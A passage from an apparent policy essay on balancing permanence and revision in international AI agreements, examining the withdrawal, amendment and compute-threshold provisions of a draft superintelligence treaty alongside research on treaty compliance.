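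Partner countries have a separate claim to some durability. A country that has shut down a training programme because of another government's promise needs time to adjust if that promise ends. A year's notice gives it that time and still leaves the final decision to voters in the country that made the promise. Government contracts, which Posner and Vermeule discuss, are similar in that a later government can break one if it pays damages.

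Treaties generally let their members leave, so supporters can also say that a new government is rarely trapped, but the right to leave may give that government little freedom. One example is the draft treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published to go with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. *Article XV* allows a state to withdraw after 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months, the state must surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. After it leaves, other states could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence, with military force as a last resort.

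A new government could leave the treaty proposed in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* without recovering the freedom its predecessor gave up. According to the draft's own notes, the duties on a departing state go beyond those its writers found in earlier treaties. Terms this severe are hard to defend unless the danger is close to what the book claims.

### Agreements that last because they ask for little

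Even people who want commitments to last should not assume that a commitment has succeeded because it survived. By the 1990s a group of scholars had observed that states mostly keep their regulatory treaties despite little punishment for breaking them. They concluded that enforcement mattered less than technical help, openness and good ways of settling disputes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states tend to sign the treaties they expect to keep.

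They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her district and in one that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has not considered that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues also use a model of two countries with tariffs of 100% to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. The countries agree to cut their tariffs, and each threatens to raise them again if the other cheats. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern should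 apply wherever each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

The historical evidence mostly fits. The SALT II agreement let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more and had far more compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers were nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced.

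The START nuclear arms agreement is harder to explain, because it cut warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system would have brought large cuts anyway. That may be true but is difficult to test.

If they are right, counting the AI commitments that survived an election is little help in predicting whether a demanding one would. The UK–Canada partnership, for example, has lasted but requires little of either government. An agreement that requires a 50% cut in some danger and achieves 30% does more good than one that requires and achieves 5%, although the first has the worse compliance record. A better test of an AI commitment is what it led a government to do that it would not otherwise have done, such as letting foreign inspectors test an unreleased model. By that test, a demanding agreement that ended after three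 years could count as a success.

Negotiators who want a deeper agreement need to decide what a government would lose by breaking it, such as access to partners' test results, because a longer term alone gives a government no extra reason to comply.

### Clauses that trade permanence against revision

A commitment can be permanent in some respects and temporary in others. The clauses below differ mainly in what happens if a new government does nothing, which is quite likely when it has other priorities.

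| Clause | What it does | If a new government does nothing | Main risk for an AI commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Ends the commitment on a set date unless governments renew it | The commitment ends | It lapses through neglect |
| Scheduled review | Brings the parties together at fixed intervals to consider changes | The commitment continues unchanged | One party blocks every change |
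| Escape clause | Lets a party suspend a duty for a limited time without leaving | The duty continues | A state trains a dangerous model during the suspension |
| Long notice period | Delays a withdrawal | The commitment continues | A government has to follow a rule it has rejected |
| Technical annex | Lets an agreed body change details without a new treaty | The commitment continues, but its details may change | Decisions move further from voters |

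Posner and Vermeule call sunset clauses the mirror image of entrenchment. An unrepealable law stops a later legislature from ending a policy, while a sunset clause requires it to act to keep one. Letting a commitment lapse is therefore easy, but expiry is not certain. President George W. Bush's 2001 and 2003 tax cuts were due to end in 2010, but Levinson and Sachs cite research suggesting that the cuts' designers expected political pressure to extend them. Congress later made most of them permanent. As with the short commodity agreements Koremenos studied, renewal is more likely if members would miss the benefits. An expiry date about a year after an American presidential election would give a new administration time to learn what those benefits are.

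Scheduled reviews let a new government ask for changes without threatening to leave. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, but they meet every five years to review it. The draft AI treaty provides for a review every three years, so every four-year presidential term would include at least one. Three years may still be too long, given that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP grew from one to about 30 in roughly two years. According to the draft's own notes, the interval may need to be shorter.

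Escape clauses suit duties to publish test results better than limits on training. A government under cyberattack could stop publishing results for six months and then resume, and its partners would lose little. If it suspended a limit on training instead, it could finish a dangerous model in those six months and still have it afterwards. Under Article IV of the draft treaty, states could make exceptions only if two thirds of an international council authorised them, for purposes such as medical technology.

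How much notice a government should give before withdrawing depends on what its partners have given up. A few weeks' notice may be enough to end an exchange of test methods, but a country that has dismantled its training clusters could need more than a year to rebuild them.

### How the draft treaty separates details from purposes

The draft treaty relies heavily on technical changes that don't require a new treaty. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but *Article III* lets a new international agency change that number. If waiting would be dangerous, the agency's director-general could change it immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from a 15-member council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. If the council could not reach a consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members voting would decide. Since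 ten members make a quorum, six votes could change the rule for every party.

*Article XIV* makes the treaty's purposes and voting rules much harder to change than its details. A third of the parties must agree to consider such an amendment, and a single vote against defeats it. A change to the details takes effect if the council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days. According to the annotated draft, the high bar should protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it, while the easier procedure reflects how fast AI changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar distinction between amendments and technical changes.

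In practice it may be hard to tell details from purposes. Changing the training limit would count as a change of detail, but the council would largely abolish the treaty if it raised the limit a thousandfold, and could stop a good deal of ordinary research if it lowered the limit by the same factor.

The annex also brings back the democratic objection, because it lets an international body update the rules. Other governments could outvote an American president elected to loosen the limits, and that president might then leave the agreement.

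The later proposal by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China much more control. They would be the council's only members at first, and MIRI explains that either could veto a technical change. Both governments might find that easier to accept, but if they disagreed, the old threshold would stay in place while algorithms improved. An emergency reduction would expire after 30 days if either objected.

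Negotiators could reduce both problems by limiting how far the council can move a threshold on its own. They might let it raise or lower a training threshold by majority vote, up to a factor of ten, and require every government's consent for larger changes. Legislators who approved the treaty would then know how far the council could go without them. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a tenfold range would last a little over three years, so the parties could reset the range at each three-yearly review.
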